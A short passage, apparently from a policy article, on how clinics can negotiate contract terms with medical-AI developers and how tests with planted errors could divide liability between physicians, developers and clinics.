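Clinics can get some of this by contract, without waiting for legislation. NSO advises them to use their bargaining power as buyers to obtain indemnification and the information needed to monitor the AI, and to require the developer to carry adequate insurance. They should also insist that disclaimers in the terms of use don't apply. A large hospital can probably win such terms, while a small practice may have to accept the standard contract.

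Planted-error tests could help divide the remaining liability. Suppose that, with the usual time and screen, 18 of 20 careful physicians notice an invented allergy. A physician who misses one should normally answer for it. If only five of 20 notice that the AI has overlooked a child's ketoacidosis, the developer and the clinic should bear most of the cost, because they chose to rely on a check that usually fails. This division would still give physicians a reason to read carefully.
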